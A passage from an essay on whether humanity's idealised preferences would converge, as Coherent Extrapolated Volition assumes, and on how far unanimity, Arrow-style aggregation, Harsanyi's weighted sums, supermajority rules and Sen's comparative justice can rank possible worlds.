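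The theory is therefore falsifiable in principle, although nobody can run the test. The more serious weakness is that so little agreement would count as success. Agreement about paperclips would be enough to keep CEV from being totally incoherent, but it would not help Ana and Ben answer any question about liberty or tradition.

### Slavery, ice cream and everything in between

Defenders of CEV often answer that people will agree where it matters. They expect nearly everyone to agree, after reflection, on whether slavery is wrong, but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The second disagreement does no harm, because everyone can have the flavour they like. Some deeper disagreements may also rest on mistakes about facts. A Catholic and an atheist have very different ideas of a perfect world, but much of the difference comes from their beliefs about God, and at least one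 of them is wrong.

The argument works only if every disagreement that survives reflection is like one about ice cream, where people can go their separate ways. Not all contested moral questions fit, though some probably depend on facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. That belief is partly a prediction about what happens to children whose parents don't hit them, so evidence could change it. The same paper adds up the adult populations, including dissenters, of countries where surveys find majorities against accepting homosexuality, and arrives at well over two billion people. Someone who objects because of what he thinks God commands might change his mind if he lost that belief, but someone who values the traditional family for its own sake might not.

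He also probably wouldn't see this as a matter of taste, because he cares about how other people live. The same goes for a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, an example from *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). We can't leave the baker and the couple each to their own preference, because the baker wants to be free to refuse and the couple want a right to service.

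Yudkowsky's own hardest case has the same structure. A machine that extrapolated each infant separately might find no desire in the infant's mind to become an ordinary adult, and might turn the infant into a bizarre "super-infant". He suspects that 95 per cent of people would want to prevent this, while a few would think individual rights forbade any interference. Nobody would call this disagreement a question of taste, but he doesn't claim to know that reflection would settle it, and the same infant can't become both an ordinary adult and a super-infant.

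Leaving options open favours one side on questions of this kind. If Ana and Ben can't agree and the machine lets everyone choose how to live, Ana gets most of what she wants. But Ben wants to live in a society where people keep to certain traditions, and he can't get that by keeping to them on his own.

Agreement about slavery is also weaker evidence than it seems for agreement elsewhere. Two people may both condemn torture, one because it causes suffering and the other because it violates a right, and never notice the difference in ordinary life. They would notice it if they had to decide whether to violate a few rights to end a great deal of suffering. Principles that support the same judgments in familiar cases may support different ones in unfamiliar cases, and a theory meant to guide the whole future of humanity will have to cover many of those.

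### Rational convergence as an optional axiom

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares, and regard CEV as perhaps the purest example of that search. They read Yudkowsky as implying that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. They think societies contain disagreements that argument cannot resolve. In their view, a society holds together because it has ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and shared norms of behaviour.

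In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that under ideal conditions, with enough time and information and no bias or coercion, rational agents will converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got different but consistent geometries, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that one can likewise drop convergence and still have a workable theory of ethics and AI safety. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a huge patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep.

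The comparison with geometry is not quite right, because whether people would agree on reflection is a question about people, which we cannot settle by choosing an axiom. The authors partly accept this, since they also call for empirical study of convergence and cite research on political disagreements that persist despite education and information. That research is evidence against the view that a little more schooling would produce agreement. We can infer less from it about people who knew every relevant fact and had centuries to think, but nobody has evidence about such people, so this gap does not help the defenders of CEV either.

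Leibo and colleagues also read too much into one of Yudkowsky's examples when they take it to show that both sides discover a single volition they agree on. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who ask what they would advise an atheist building the same machine to do. They can't persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would tell him to extrapolate everyone, and they decide to follow the same advice themselves. The two sides agree on the method but expect different results, since the programmers still think the extrapolation will lead to Islam and the atheist does not. Arbital makes the same point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method, and it adds that people's extrapolated volitions probably would disagree about some things.

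A better objection to the method is that communities differ about what makes an argument convincing, as Leibo and colleagues point out. Some look to repeatable experiments, others to sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Arbital's criterion for valid progress relies partly on argument, so it presupposes some view about which arguments are good. If a village elder and a physicist each extrapolated people by their own standards, they might get different results, and neither could appeal to the criterion without begging the question. The physicist can say that her standards make better predictions about medicine and bridges. That is a good reason to follow them in correcting Fred's belief about the box, but we can't tell from predictions which arguments about tradition ought to move Ben.

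The paper goes further and does not assume convergence on any kind of question, even questions that look factual. It argues that we absorb our own culture's morality as a whole and cannot tell by introspection which parts other cultures share. (The political theorist Michael Walzer called the rich morality of a particular culture "thick" and the abstract principles that cultures might have in common "thin".) This may well be true of introspection, but people can also find out what they share by talking to people from other cultures. The paper also later separates disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values. With that concession, its authors and Yudkowsky both expect convergence on some questions and not on others.

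Even survival, they argue, is not a neutral goal. Many cultures place sacred values above it, and a campaign to stop AI from killing everyone would take money from the care of the sick or from other causes. The point about money shows that people disagree about how much to spend on safety, but they can do so while all ranking survival above extinction. Sacred values are a more serious problem. A person who would rather die than see a holy place destroyed may still prefer today's world to ruin, but she might not prefer survival to ruin if survival required destroying the holy place.

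Both papers replace the search for shared values with the question "How can we live together?" This question is useful for a society's immediate problems, and courts and elections do let people with opposed values share a country. But it does not tell us what would count as improvement. Leibo and colleagues admit that the norms of a stable society can be terrible, and give slavery as an example. A reformer who asks whether a peaceful but unjust arrangement should change needs some way to rank outcomes other than by how little conflict they involve. Leibo and colleagues themselves speak of "collective flourishing" and treat violent breakdown as something to avoid, which already amounts to a rough direction of improvement.

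### Reflection without a shared endpoint

Some defenders of idealisation grant that extrapolating humanity's preferences, like extrapolating Mira's, requires a judgement about what counts as reflection. Yudkowsky didn't mind if different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, as long as people ended up somewhere good. But this requires a standard of good other than the procedure's output, because otherwise every stable result would qualify.

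Another suggestion is to judge outcomes by hindsight, preferring those that people would be happier to have chosen than the alternatives. This might produce more agreement, since very different people may look back with gratitude on health and friendship. But anyone who wants cooperation now must forecast what people will be glad of later, and others will suspect that the forecast is biased towards the forecaster's values.

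Kazeev and Phan keep an idealised target but object to making it depend on what humanity would want, calling CEV "volitional all the way down". They instead propose a fixed floor for AI systems of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They argue that each of these depends on something outside people's preferences, as accuracy depends on reality. They would let systems adapt to different cultures above that floor, both in surface matters such as language and in real conflicts of value, such as between growth and conservation.

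This places contested questions between slavery and ice cream, but the floor may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They object to AI systems that endorse hitting children, yet by their own count the practice is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence that it harms children might exclude it on grounds of competence, but only for someone who already counts the child's welfare as the outcome that matters. The floor also depends on volition more than it appears to. Kazeev and Phan argue that its standards should be binding because humans aspire to them when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is an appeal to idealised preferences.

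In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask AI developers to promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They observe that avoiding harm is easier to justify "regardless of the values at stake", which is close to Yudkowsky's reason for making "no" easier than "yes". They picture several stable patterns of flourishing, suited to different people and circumstances, rather than one that everybody should reach. They keep a modest form of idealisation, in which a person may authorise a system to align her daily choices with her higher-order goals.

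Consent of this kind avoids much of the danger of extrapolating people against their will. If Fred asks a machine to help him hate Steve less, nobody has imposed a better self on him. But consent works only for choices that one person can authorise. The couple can't consent for the baker, and Ana's permission to pursue liberty doesn't bind Ben.

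## The Pareto frontier over human preferences

Ana cannot consent on Ben's behalf, but she doesn't need to if he would also want the change. World X is *Pareto better* than world Y if everyone's idealised preferences rank X at least as high as Y, and at least one person's idealised preferences rank X higher. This is the intersection ordering with one viewpoint per person, defined so that someone who is indifferent cannot block a comparison.

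The usual definition of a Pareto improvement is looser, because it requires only that somebody prefers the change and nobody disprefers it. The two definitions are equivalent for Ana, Ben and Chi, who can each compare any two worlds. Mira can't, and Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that the looser definition produces cycles among people like her. Suppose Mira ranks world 2 above world 1 but can't compare world 3 with either. A second person ranks world 3 above world 2 but can't compare world 1 with either, and a third ranks world 1 above world 3 but can't compare world 2 with either. If they go from world 1 to 2, then to 3 and back to 1, somebody prefers each step and nobody disprefers it. None of these steps is an improvement on the stricter definition, because at each step two people don't rank the new world at least as high as the old one. People whose rankings still have gaps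 after reflection therefore need the stricter definition.

### Towards the frontier and along it

L, H and T are on the Pareto frontier, and S is inside it. We can show the difference between moving towards the frontier and moving along it by leaving Chi out for now and giving Ana and Ben scores that fit their rankings.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| L (more liberty) | 10 | 2 |
| H (one disease fewer) | 8 | 6 |
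| T (more tradition) | 4 | 8 |
| S (today) | 3 | 1 |

Ana and Ben would both call a move from S to any of the other three worlds an improvement. But a move between any two of those three raises one person's score and lowers the other's, so they disagree about whether it is an improvement.

Reaching the frontier is not always an improvement, though. Suppose a fifth world, M, scores 5 for each of them. Both prefer H to M, so M is inside the frontier. L is on the frontier, but Ben would lose three points in a move from M to L. A world is on the frontier if nobody can gain without someone else losing, so a world in which one person owns everything might be on it. Everyone can call a change "up" only if it moves towards the frontier and leaves nobody worse off.

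Even these changes can settle a question that people disagree about. If society moves from S to L, Ana and Ben both gain, but Ana will then oppose any move to H or T. So Ben has a reason to resist the move to L and hold out for T, and the two may still have to bargain even though they agree that L is better than S.

### What is left of Arrow's theorem

A cleverer rule might rank L, H and T as well. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied which procedures can turn people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting a few conditions that look reasonable. The procedure has to work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers X to Y, society must rank X above Y. How society ranks X and Y may depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of some third option. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only procedure that meets these conditions is a dictatorship,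 in which society prefers whatever one particular person prefers (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

Arrow's theorem is about social rankings that are both transitive and complete, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) explains. A direction of improvement does not need to rank every pair of options. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped completeness and kept the other requirements. He found that there must then be an *oligarchy*, which is a dictator if it has only one member. Society ranks X above Y when all the oligarchy's members prefer X to Y, and leaves the pair unranked when two of them disagree about it.

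The second power is a veto, and a version of the voting cycle shows where it comes from. Suppose Ana and Ben always get their way when they agree, but neither can do so alone. Ana ranks L first, then H, then T. Ben ranks T first, then L, then H. Chi ranks H first, then T, then L. Ana and Ben both prefer L to H, so society ranks L above H. If society also ranked T above L, transitivity would require it to rank T above H, which only Ben prefers. Under Arrow's conditions, anyone who prevails alone against everybody else on one pair must prevail on every pair, so Ben would be a dictator, contradicting the assumption that he needs Ana. So society cannot rank T above L as long as Ana prefers L.

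If the procedure must treat people alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark proved that if the procedure also satisfies a Pareto condition that covers cases where some people are indifferent, the only rule left is the Pareto relation itself. This is a strong argument for the agreement answer, because its defenders don't have to assume that unanimity is the right standard. Anyone who accepts the other conditions, treats people equally and refuses to rank worlds in cycles must also accept unanimity as the standard.

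Under the Pareto rule, one dissenter can block any comparison. Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. A dictator ranks nearly everything but represents only himself, while a rule that represents everybody leaves every contested pair unranked. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who warned that when everyone is an oligarch, society is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Gibbard was writing about how to govern a group. His complaint is weaker against a ranking of worlds, because leaving two worlds unranked doesn't forbid a move from one to the other. People who benefit from an injustice can stop its removal from counting as an agreed improvement, which is why critics say Pareto judgements favour the status quo, but it doesn't follow that society must keep the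 injustice.

Economists have tried several ways to get more out of Arrow's conditions. Sen studied a rule that treats every contested pair as a tie. It ranks all pairs, but it makes L exactly as good as both H and H+, although everyone prefers H+ to H. One could also give up transitivity and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle, but Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that this doesn't get rid of vetoes. Once there are more options than people, as there certainly are when the options are possible worlds, someone must have a veto over a certain number of pairs. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some one person can veto approaches 100 per cent.

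Letting the ranking leave some worlds uncompared does not avoid dictatorship if the ranking must always have a best world or a worst one. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports a theorem by Pini and colleagues that proves this under Arrow's conditions when there are three or more options. People who want to rank improvements without a dictator therefore have to accept that some combinations of preferences will produce no best world.

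### A sum without the weights

Arrow's conditions allow a procedure to use only people's rankings. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also uses their preferences between gambles. Suppose that the scores in the table describe these preferences too. Ana's 8 for H then means that she is indifferent between H for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of L and a one-third chance of T, since two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 4 is 8. Suppose also that society's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, as each person's do, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is, and ranks one higher whenever it is Pareto better.

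Harsanyi showed from these assumptions that society's score is a weighted sum of people's scores. If two gambles have the same expected score for every person, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's score therefore depends only on people's scores. A gamble's score for society, like its score for Ana or Ben, is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The only way to combine people's scores that is consistent with this averaging is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results, plus perhaps a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The Pareto condition makes every weight positive.

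So if one accepts unanimity and applies it to gambles, one ends up with the weighing answer, which can compare any two worlds. Let Ana's weight be *w* and Ben's 1 − *w*. The four social scores are

- L: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
- H: 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*
- T: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*
- S: 3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

T wins if Ana's weight is below one-third, H wins if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and L wins if it is above two-thirds. S ranks below H, L and T at every weight. A move towards the frontier that makes nobody worse off is an improvement whatever the weights are, but whether a move along the frontier is an improvement depends on the weights.

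Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a closely related result. He considers two parties, such as two countries, deciding how a machine should act for both. He calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. If the machine may choose between policies at random, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of what the two parties expect to get. Choosing a place on the frontier therefore means choosing the weights.

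The theorem does not supply the weights. If Ana multiplied all her scores by ten, they would still describe the same choices between gambles, and a weight one-tenth as large would give the same social ranking. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) note in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that one can absorb the weights into the scores and write a plain sum. So even with gambles, the weighing answer needs a common unit. Unanimity can't supply one, because Ana and Ben disagree about the comparisons that the weights would settle.

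McCarthy and colleagues also ask how much of the theorem still holds if people and society have gaps in their rankings. They drop the requirement of completeness, and they drop continuity, which rules out treating one good as infinitely more important than another. They add a condition that, in its simplest form, requires society to leave two options unranked if one person can't rank them and everyone else is indifferent. The result is still a sum, but each term may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. One list is higher than another only if it is at least as high in every place and higher in some.

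Mira's scores at her three endpoints form such a list. The research post beats moving home by 3 points at the first endpoint but loses by 2 and 3 points at the others, so she can't rank the two. Suppose the research would also benefit other people by a total of 5 points on the same scale. The combined differences are then 8, 3 and 2 points, all positive, so the research is better overall. If the benefit to others were only 2 points, the differences would be 5, 0 and −1, and the two options would remain unranked. Under a weighted sum, then, two options that one person can't rank can still be ranked overall if the benefits to other people are large enough. But this again requires a common scale, and the theorem is no more help in finding one for lists than for single numbers.

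### How thin unanimity is

Without weights, everything depends on how often people agree. Suppose each of *n* people prefers X to Y with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Let *p* be 0.999999, so that only one person in a million is likely to dissent, and let *n* be 8 billion. Then

0.999999^8,000,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−3475

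which is a decimal point followed by 3,474 zeros and a 4. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

People's preferences are not independent, because people share a biology, many share a culture, and the same arguments might persuade or fail to persuade them all. If their preferences were perfectly correlated, the chance of unanimity would be 0.999999 rather than almost zero. The calculation shows that high agreement is not enough for unanimity, but because preferences are correlated, it does not estimate how much humanity would agree on reflection. Anyone who expects unanimity among 8 billion people needs to name a common cause strong enough to produce it without exceptions. At this level of agreement there would be 8,000 dissenters on average, whether or not preferences were independent.

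People who don't care either way don't prevent unanimity, so it is easier to reach on a small local change than on a large one. If a village gets a new well, most of humanity will have no view. But whole worlds differ in many ways at once, and it would be surprising if nobody minded any of the differences. If even one person, after all the reflection anyone could ask for, still wanted everyone to die, the Pareto relation would leave today's world (S) and ruin (R) unranked. To exclude his preferences as inadmissible, one would need a reason other than that he disagrees with everybody else.

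### When 99 people in 100 agree

An obvious remedy is to require agreement from nearly everyone, as the definition of partial convergence allows, but this can produce cycles even when the agreement is overwhelming.

Suppose 100 people rank 100 worlds, numbered 1 to 100. The first person's ranking, from worst to best, runs from 1 to 100. The second person's runs from 2 to 100, with 1 at the top. The third person's runs from 3 to 100, followed by 1 and then 2 at the top. The pattern continues, so everyone has the same circular order but starts in a different place. When society moves from world 1 to world 2, everyone approves except the second person, who falls from her best world to her worst. Only the third person opposes the move from world 2 to world 3. Every later move also has 99 supporters and one opponent, including the move from world 100 back to world 1, so after 100 moves society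 is back at world 1.

Preferences like these are ordinary. They can arise, for example, when 100 people stand on a ladder of wealth and care only about their own wealth. At each step, the richest person drops to the bottom and everyone else moves up a rung. Ninety-nine people will vote for every step, although after 100 steps everyone is back on their original rung. If each rung is worth one point to everyone, then at each step 99 people gain one point each and one person loses 99, so the total never changes. A near-unanimity rule still approves each step because it counts the people who gain without weighing the size of the single loss.

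More generally, suppose a rule ranks X above Y whenever at least *q* of *n* people prefer X. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) states that such a rule can never produce a cycle, whatever people's preferences are, if and only if the number of options is smaller than the rule's *Nakamura number*. This is the smallest number of groups, each large enough to win, such that no person belongs to all of them. It equals *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up (Freixas and Kurz, 2017, *Bounds for the Nakamura number*). If the rule requires 99 votes out of 100, its Nakamura number is 100, so it can't produce a cycle among 99 worlds but can among 100.

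Suppose a cycle has *m* steps and fewer than *n*/*m* of the *n* people object to each step. Then fewer than *n* people object to any step, so at least one person approves of every step. That person would prefer each world in the cycle to the one before it, which is impossible if their ranking is transitive. If the rule allows *n*/*m* or more people to object to each step, the objectors can be different people each time, and then nobody has to approve of every step.

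For 8 billion people, a rule that must rank a thousand worlds without any risk of a cycle can ignore dissenters only if there are fewer than 8 million of them. For a million worlds the limit falls to 8,000, which is how many dissenters we would expect if each person had a one-in-a-million chance of dissenting. A million worlds is not many, since 20 independent yes-or-no questions about how society should be distinguish more than that. With 33 questions there are more than 8 billion worlds, and only a rule that requires unanimity is certain to avoid cycles.

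This guarantee covers every possible combination of preferences, and most combinations don't form a neat circle. In *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, Tovey (1997) studied random preferences and found that cycles become very rare at any threshold above half. The reason, which he calls "disappointing", is that hardly any pair of options reaches the threshold, so the rule seldom ranks anything. Real people agree more than random ones, which makes both rankings and chains of rankings more common.

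Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, gives an example in which raising the threshold does harm. Of four options, 70 per cent of people prefer the first to the second, 66 per cent prefer the second to the third, and 64 per cent prefer the third to the first. Each of these three beats the fourth by 60 to 40. A rule that requires more than 64 per cent breaks the circle, but it also discards every judgement against the fourth option, so it allows a ranking with the fourth option at the top. Okumura proposes using all the thresholds at once, so that larger majorities take precedence where there is a circle and smaller ones still count elsewhere. This ranks the four options in the order listed above. The method doesn't help with the 100 worlds, because every step has the same support and there is no weakest one to drop.

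Avoiding the circle by leaving some steps unranked would require leaving at least two of them unranked. Eckersley (2019) proves this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* for circles formed by moral principles that each seem compelling. If society still ranked 99 of the 100 steps, transitivity would settle the remaining comparison too. Since all 100 steps have equal support, there is no reason to choose any particular two, and treating them alike means leaving them all unranked, as the unanimity rule would.

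Near-unanimity is still useful over a few steps. If 99 per cent of people approve of each step, after ten steps at least 90 per cent must prefer the end to the beginning, because each step can add at most 1 per cent to those who object. After 50 steps the guaranteed share falls to half, and after 100 there is no guarantee. A society that relied on near-unanimity could protect itself by comparing each new world with the one it started from, as well as with the one before.

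Duddy and Piggins propose a "proportional rule" that ranks options by degrees. If two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, then X is better than Y to degree two-thirds. One dissenter among 8 billion can keep a comparison from being completely true but can't make it false, which is a much weaker veto than the one Gibbard feared. They prove that a rule of this kind can be transitive only in a sense that lets the degree fall to zero along a chain of comparisons. X may be somewhat better than Y, and Y somewhat better than Z, without X being better than Z to any degree. For humanity, the rule would allow a claim such as "better to degree 0.999999", but a long series of such improvements may not add up to progress.

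### Preferences about other people's lives

In many disagreements, unlike the one about ice cream, people also care about how others live. Such preferences increase the number of dissenters and can make a unanimous preference conflict with personal freedom.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a very weak form of liberalism, which holds that some choices should belong to one person, such as whether she sleeps on her back or her belly, even if most people have a preference about it. Sen's best-known example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does. They rank these outcomes as follows.

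| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would rather see Prude forced to read it.

On the liberal principle, Prude decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers that nobody does, so that is better for society. Lewd likewise decides whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. The result is a cycle, as in Econlib's account of the example. Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it,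 which is better than Prude reading it.

If each man decides for himself, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. Of the three outcomes, only this one is off the frontier, because both men would prefer Prude to read it instead. A move "towards the frontier" would therefore have the odd result that the man who hates the book reads it and the man who wants to read it doesn't.

They could sign a contract to that effect, and then nobody would have violated anyone's rights. But Prude would be tempted to skip the chapters, and Lewd to find another copy, so somebody would have to watch what each of them read. One could instead ignore preferences about other people's lives. Then Prude doesn't read, Lewd does, and each has what he wants for himself. But a wish to stop one's neighbour from beating his children is also a preference about someone else's life, and few people would want to ignore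 that. To separate it from Prude's wish, one needs a view about which parts of life are a person's own business, and people who disagree about liberty and tradition also disagree about this.

Idealisation would remove some of these preferences and not others. If Prude objects to Lewd's reading because he thinks the book turns people into criminals, better information could change his mind. But there may be no mistake to correct if he thinks enjoying such a book is bad in itself. Letting each man describe the situation in his own terms, with Lewd calling it reading a novel and Prude calling it an act of corruption, wouldn't help. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle returns even when people see the same events from different perspectives.

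Ben's wish to live among people who keep certain traditions is probably of the same kind, since he has already learned every relevant fact. If such preferences survive reflection, people will still disagree about the worlds along the frontier.

### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Sometimes people agree only because at least one of them is wrong. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this "spurious unanimity". He objected that the Pareto principle treats all agreement alike, whether people share their reasons or have incompatible ones. *Philippe Mongin*, an article on his life and work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

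Suppose that peace is worth 0 to each country, victory 10 and defeat −20, and that each country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of victory. Each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the war, so both prefer it to peace. They can't both be right to expect a gain, because a country gains on average only if its chance of winning is more than two-thirds, and the two chances can't add up to more than one. Whatever the true chances are, the two countries' expected payoffs add up to −10. So the war is a Pareto improvement if each country judges it by its own beliefs, but not under any single set of beliefs about who will win.

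Opposite values can combine with opposite beliefs in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben both support a new school system, Ana because she thinks it will make young people more independent, and Ben because he thinks it will make them more attached to tradition. Once they see its effects, one of them will change sides.

Idealisation removes spurious unanimity of this kind, because Ana and Ben would know what the schools do before they ranked them. It therefore removes agreements as well as disagreements, so surveys of what people want today could overstate or understate what they would agree on after reflection. Ana and Ben might instead know exactly what H is like and both still prefer it to S, one because healthy people are freer and the other because more grandparents live to teach their grandchildren. No further fact would then make them disagree, because neither reason depends on a mistake.

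The problem returns if even idealised people assign different probabilities to something uncertain, such as how a society will develop over a thousand years. Harsanyi's weighted sum then no longer works. Suppose Ana and Ben own a cake together. Ana is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it won't. They could agree that Ana gets the cake if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't. Each would then expect nine-tenths of a cake, which both prefer to half. A planner with fixed weights and a single forecast would have no reason to arrange this, because its preference between Ana and Ben would not depend on the weather.

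Critch proves that a machine acting for two such people must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs if its policy is to be Pareto optimal. Over time, it must also give more weight to whichever of them better predicts its observations. If both start with a weight of one-half and it rains, Ana's weight rises to nine-tenths and she gets the cake, as if she had won a bet with Ben.

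But the bet over the cake has the same structure as the war, because no single probability of rain would lead both Ana and Ben to expect more than half the cake. We could call something an improvement only if there is at least one set of beliefs under which everyone, if they shared it, would expect to gain. This would rule out the war, but it would also rule out the bet, which Ana and Ben both want and which, unlike the war, destroys nothing.

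## Sen's comparisons without an ideal, and the Human Development Index

If all eight billion people had to agree on a comparison, very few would be settled, because any one person could reject it for any reason or none. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen instead looks for comparisons that different reasons all support, even if not every person accepts them.

Sen argues against a tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls, in which philosophers begin by describing perfectly just institutions. His critic Laura Valentini explains that he thinks we can compare two real societies without such a description, and that having one would not settle the comparison. Another critic, Riley, says Sen had already concluded in a 2006 essay that philosophers should stop asking what a just society is.

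### Two mountains and a flute

Sen thinks we can compare two imperfect societies without referring to an ideal one, just as we can measure whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without referring to Everest, which is higher than both. Ana, Ben and Chi can likewise rank today's world above ruin without any idea of what a perfect world would be like.

The mountain analogy makes comparing societies look a little too easy, because there is no agreed measure of justice as there is of height. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) points out that anyone who compares real societies must work out how to weigh different principles of justice, and argues that this depends on a theory of the ideal. The first point is right, but the second doesn't follow, because we can have principles for comparing societies without knowing which society would satisfy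 them perfectly.

Knowing the ideal would also not be enough to rank imperfect societies. Suppose a perfect society would score 10 for liberty and 10 for equality. Society X scores 10 and 4, and society Y scores 6 and 7. If we add up the shortfalls, X is 6 points from the ideal and Y is 7, so X is closer. If we measure in a straight line, as on a map, X is 6 away and Y is 5, so Y is closer. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of the ideal and still disagree about which society is closer to it. Sen adds that an option can be more like the best one without being better. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

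Sen also doubts that people would agree on one ideal. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. A utilitarian would probably give it to Anne because she would get the most out of it, an economic egalitarian to Bob, and a libertarian to Carla. An outsider with no stake in the flute could accept any of these arguments, so the dispute isn't just a clash of interests. Sen thinks more than one of the arguments may survive all the criticism we can offer.

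People who disagree about which child should get the flute can still agree on plenty. Suppose a fourth child, Dan, is richer than the others, owns three flutes that he never plays, and had no part in making this one. The utilitarian and the egalitarian would both rather give the flute to Anne than to Dan. The libertarian is indifferent, since neither child made it. So giving the flute to Anne is better than giving it to Dan, and so is giving it to Bob or Carla.

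### Reasons instead of persons

Sen's general method is to take every viewpoint that survives public scrutiny and keep the comparisons on which they all agree. Like the Pareto relation, this is an intersection ordering, but each viewpoint is a body of reasons rather than one person's preferences.

The scrutiny has to be open to outsiders. Sen takes this from Adam Smith, who asked how our conduct would look to an impartial spectator, including one from far away. Smith's example was infanticide, which even educated Athenians accepted because it was the custom. Perhaps only an outsider would have asked them for a better reason than custom.

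Under the Pareto relation, one man who still wanted everyone to die could prevent us from saying that today's world is better than ruin. On Sen's method, he could do so only if he had a reason that stood up to questioning by the people he wants dead. A viewpoint can also count when none of the people affected holds it, so a good argument for farmed animals counts whether or not Dov is there to make it. And one person may hold several viewpoints, as when someone is torn between the views of Anne, Bob and Carla.

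Agreement is also easier to find, because there are far fewer serious arguments about justice than there are people. But "survives" is hard to define. If a viewpoint survives as long as anybody still defends it, everyone regains a veto, but if it fails once most people reject it, a majority can eliminate any minority view it dislikes. Sen relies on continuing discussion, so the ordering is always provisional. Ben may also suspect that relying on discussion favours Ana, because people who value a tradition often can't put its value into words.

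David Estlund has a different objection. If justice is only comparative, we can call one society less just than another, but we can't call slavery unjust, because that requires a line between the just and the unjust. Estlund is right that we want to make such judgements. But we can tell whether a change is for the better without that line, just as we can see that a child has grown without knowing what height counts as tall.

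### A climb that leads away from the summit

The main objection to Sen's method is that a society following it one step at a time may not get closer to the ideal, because getting closer may require becoming less just for a while. Gerald Gaus develops this objection in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) by adding a second dimension to the mountains. As Gaus (2018) later explained, a society climbs by becoming more just and moves sideways by becoming more like the ideal.

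This can happen when institutions affect one another. Suppose a country with strict rules against dismissing workers and no unemployment benefit scores 60 out of 100 for justice. If it relaxed the rules without introducing a benefit, people who lost their jobs would have nothing to live on, and the score would fall to 45. If it introduced the benefit but kept the rules, taxes would rise and few people would gain, so the score would fall to 55. Both reforms together would raise the score to 80, but a government that judges one reform at a time will reject both.

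With many institutions there can be many peaks. The next table puts seven societies in a row, each one reform away from its neighbours.

| Society | A | B | C (today) | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 50 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

The only step up from C is to B. Both of B's neighbours are lower, so a society that accepts only improvements will then stay at 70. G is four reforms from C in the other direction, and the first two would make society worse than it is today. The move from C to B is therefore an improvement that takes society further from G, the best society within reach.

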